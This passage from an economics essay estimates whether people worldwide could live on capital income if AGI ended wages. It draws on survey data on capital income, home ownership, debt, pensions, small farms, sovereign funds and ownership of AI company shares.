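Far fewer people receive that much. *Capitalization of the World* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) uses household surveys from 51 countries with 4.56 billion people to measure cash income from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions around 2020. It divides each household's capital income equally among its members. The average was $774 per person a year, but 58 percent of people received nothing and only 27 percent received more than $100. A person at the 75th percentile of capital income received $122, and one at the 99th received $16,326.

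If incomes between those last two points follow a smooth curve, around 7 percent of people received at least $1,095. Around 4 percent received at least three times as much, and fewer than 1 percent received at least $20,000.

Higher returns would not help people who have no investments. Suppose everyone's cash capital income rose fivefold, as it might if returns went from 4 to 20 percent. Someone would then need $219 of such income today to reach $1,095. Fewer than a quarter of people have that much, and 58 percent have none.

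These surveys miss some capital income, and they miss more of it in poor countries. Milanovic and Ranaldi also deliberately leave out the value of living in one's own home and the income of self-employed people, including farmers. These exclusions explain much of the difference between 40 percent and 7 percent.

### Homes, debts and pensions

UBS reports that for most people with up to $5 million, the home they live in is their biggest asset. Suppose the household of four from the first section owns a $400,000 house and nothing else. At a 4 percent return, $360,000 in investments would cover the $14,400 it needs each year. The house is worth more than that but produces no cash. It saves the family $4,800 a year in rent, and the family still has to find $9,600 for food, energy and water.

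The family could sell the house, buy a simpler one for $120,000 and invest the other $280,000. That would pay $11,200 a year, which is enough. This works only if cheap houses remain available, and if wages collapsed, many families would try to do the same at once.

Mortgages make the problem worse. A family with a $400,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage has net wealth of $100,000. In the table, $100,000 at a 20 percent return pays for the rich-country budget, but this family receives no return and owes $15,000 a year in interest at 5 percent. If it has a variable-rate loan and interest rates rise to 20 percent along with returns, it owes $60,000 a year in interest. Without wages, it would lose the house. Debt equals more than a quarter of households' gross wealth in Norway and about 11 percent in the United States.

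Private pensions are also capital, and including them raises the average cash income from capital in the surveys by almost half, from $523 to $774. But most pension income goes to people who are well off, and younger savers often can't withdraw their pensions for decades.

State pensions reach many more people. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that about 80 percent of people above retirement age worldwide receive a pension, although many of these pensions are very small. The average American retiree gets about $24,000 a year from Social Security, as much as $600,000 invested at 4 percent would pay. UBS leaves these pension rights out of its wealth figures unless a fund fully backs them, so the figures understate how secure today's retirees are.

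Adding $600,000 to each retiree's wealth would still be a mistake. About nine tenths of Social Security's income comes from a tax on wages, so if wages disappeared, the government would have to tax something else to keep paying benefits. A state pension is therefore a transfer that depends on future taxes, even if it feels like property to the people who paid in. Younger people would also stop earning new pension rights when they stopped working.

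### Families who live from their own land

Wealth in dollars is a poor measure of security for a family that eats what it grows. Suppose a family of five owns three acres worth $3,000 and harvests a third as much wheat per acre as American farmers do. That is enough grain for all five. The family fails every test in the table, but it could still feed itself however far wages fell or rents rose.

Many people are in roughly this position. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2021 that the world has about 608 million farms, 84 percent of them smaller than five acres. If four or five people live on each small farm, that comes to more than two billion. These farms cover only about 12 percent of the world's farmland but grow around a third of its food.

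We can't count all two billion people on small farms as safe. Some rent their land, and others farm it by custom without a registered title, so property law might not protect them against a company that wants it. Many farms are too small to feed a family all year. Farmers also need cash for fertilizer, medicine and school, and they often earn it working for others. If those jobs disappeared, a bad harvest or an illness could force them to sell the land.

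Landless rural families are in the worst position, as they were in Bengal and Bangladesh. There seems to be no reliable recent global count of them. A 2011 Indian government census found that 101 million rural households, or 56 percent, owned no farmland. About 54 million of these lived mainly from casual manual labor. They had more than 200 million members, who would lose most of their income if farm and building work were automated.

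### What equal shares would pay

The world's capital already produces enough income to keep everyone alive. World income is about €14,000 ($16,300) per person a year. The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* estimates that 47 percent of it goes to the owners of capital, up from 39 percent in 1980. The table shows how much each person would get if this capital income were split equally, and how much the average person in the poorest half would get if it were split in proportion to the wealth people own today.

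| Income paid out | Equal shares, per day | Poorest half with 2% of wealth, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Today's capital income | $21 | $0.84 |
| All of today's income, if it went to capital | $45 | $1.78 |

If today's capital income were shared equally, each person would receive seven times the extreme poverty line. The household of four would receive about $30,600 a year, more than twice the price of its bundle. If the bundle tripled in price to $43,200, the household could no longer buy it from capital income alone and would need an equal share of all income, which would be $65,000.

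These figures are upper limits, because they leave nothing for new investment. But paying everyone $3 a day would take only about 14 percent of today's capital income. If the poverty line tripled to $9 a day, paying everyone that much would take 43 percent.

If machines did all the work and the economy stayed the same size, the poorest half would have less income, because they would lose all their wages and gain only another 94 cents a day from capital. The economy would have to grow about 1.7-fold for their capital income to average $3 a day, or fivefold for $9. Growth like that is quite possible after AGI, but it would raise the average only if small owners kept their share. Even then, some people could still receive much less than the average.

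Governments already own about a seventh of the world's wealth, after subtracting their debts. According to the World Inequality Lab, this net public wealth equals 80 to 90 percent of a year's world income, while all wealth together equals more than 600 percent. A seventh is roughly the share that would pay everyone $3 a day, but much of what governments own consists of roads, schools and offices that earn no money. East Asia is the only region where net public wealth is large and rising. It is close to zero in Europe and in South and Southeast Asia, and governments in North America and Oceania owe more than they own.

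### The United States, Norway, India and Niger

The next table applies the same returns to people in different countries. For the United States and Norway, it uses the median adult. For India and sub-Saharan Africa, where comparable medians are harder to find, it uses the average adult in the poorer half and adjusts wealth for the lower prices there.

| Adult | Wealth | Daily income at 4% | Daily income at 20% |
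|---|---|---|---|
| United States, median | $69,000 | $7.56 | $38 |
| Norway, median | $140,000 | $15 | $77 |
| India, average in the poorer half | About $3,900 | $0.43 | $2.14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, average in the poorer half | About $600 | $0.07 | $0.33 |

The average American adult owns $696,000, but the median adult owns only a tenth of that. Even a 20 percent return on the median American's wealth wouldn't cover the rich-country budget of $55 a day. The same return would just cover it for the median Norwegian, but not if the budget's price tripled.

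Norwegians also have their public oil fund, worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year, or $9,000 per citizen. For a household of four that is $36,000, two and a half times the price of the bundle. If the bundle's price tripled, that would not quite cover it, but a 4 percent payout would. The money now goes into the state budget, which mostly pays for services, so Norwegians depend on their government to keep sharing it. But no individual can sell or gamble away a share in the fund, and children born later will benefit as much as anyone else.

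Alaska's oil fund pays residents directly, but much less. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, slightly less than the extreme poverty line.

The figures for India are less certain. Scroll.in's *Inequality in India among highest in the world* cites the World Inequality Report as saying that the richest tenth own about 65 percent of the country's wealth and the richest 1 percent own 40 percent. Two education websites, Adda247 and StudyIQ, citing the same report, put average wealth at €28,000 per adult and the poorer half's share at about 6 percent. On those figures, even a 20 percent return would leave the average Indian in the poorer half below the extreme poverty line. Shares and savings make up about a quarter of Indian households' gross wealth, and most of the rest is probably land, houses and gold.

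In sub-Saharan Africa, average wealth is a fifth of the world average, and the poorer half of the population own about 1 percent of the region's wealth. Niger is one of the poorest countries in the region, so its poorer half probably own even less than the table shows. Most people there live from farming and herding, so access to land and water matters far more to them than any return on savings. The population doubles every 20 to 25 years, which leaves less land for each child to inherit.

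### Who owns the AI companies

Anyone with money in a pension or index fund probably owns a little of Nvidia, Microsoft and other listed companies that make chips or run data centers. But most people own very few shares. Federal Reserve figures for 2025 show that the richest tenth of American households own almost nine tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, while the poorer half own about 1 percent and so would gain about $1 of every $100 that AI added to the value of those holdings.

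Suppose a family has $20,000 in an index fund, with a fifth of it in AI and chip companies. If those companies become ten times as valuable and the others don't change, the family has $56,000, which pays $2,240 a year at 4 percent. That is less than a sixth of the $14,400 it needs. With the same percentage gain, a family that started with $200,000 would have $560,000, which pays $22,400 a year, enough to live on without wages.

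Some of the most important AI companies aren't publicly traded. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation could spend its gains on the public, but nobody outside it has a legal right to a payment.

A few governments own shares in the AI industry on behalf of their citizens, so even people who have never bought a share have a stake in it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, including the big AI and chip firms. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Most countries with many poor people have nothing similar.

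### Whether ordinary assets would become more valuable

AGI could make some assets much more valuable while others lost value. The value of an asset whose income grows steadily is

price = yearly income ÷ (return investors require − yearly growth of the income).

An asset that pays $1,000 a year forever is worth $25,000 if investors require a 4 percent return. If they could earn 20 percent by investing in robots, they would pay only $5,000 for it. The owner would still get $1,000 a year, so the fall in price would hurt only owners who have to sell. But the owner would earn only 4 percent on the original $25,000, rather than 20 percent.

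The 10 and 20 percent columns in the earlier table are therefore too optimistic for many people. They apply to people whose bank raises the interest rate on their savings, or whose assets produce income that rises as fast as the return on new ones. For someone who owns a long-term bond or rents out an ordinary building, the 4 percent column still applies even if new robots earn 20 percent.

If the income grows quickly, the price can hold up or rise. Suppose farmland rent grows 18 percent a year because machines keep needing more land. At a required return of 20 percent, an acre that now earns $1,000 a year is worth $50,000. Owners of AI companies, chip factories, mines and sites near power lines could see similar gains, as long as new competitors or new supplies didn't reduce their income.

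Most families' main asset is a house, which could gain or lose value. Suppose a $300,000 house consists of a $180,000 building and a $120,000 plot. If robots could put up the same building for $60,000, the building would lose two thirds of its value. The plot might be worth $600,000 if machines or rich people bid for the site. But many plots are expensive because they are close to jobs, and if the jobs disappeared, the land could become cheaper too. Lower house prices would hurt owners who had planned to sell but help tenants.

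Over the past 30 years, the wealth of the poorest half has grown 3.4 percent a year, compared with 2.9 percent for the richest tenth and about 8 percent for billionaires. But because the poorest half started with so little, they received only 2.3 percent of the total growth, according to Andreescu and colleagues. In 2025, when stock markets rose strongly, UBS found that average wealth increased while median wealth fell in most of the markets it covered.

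Ownership is also spreading. Milanovic and Ranaldi find that the share of people with more than $100 a year (27 cents a day) in capital income rose from 12 percent in 2000 to 27 percent in 2020, mainly because of China. The richest 1 percent's share of capital income fell from 64 to 53 percent. But this is slow compared with the changes that AGI might bring. If the share of people with $100 a year kept rising at the same rate, it would take almost another century to include everyone.
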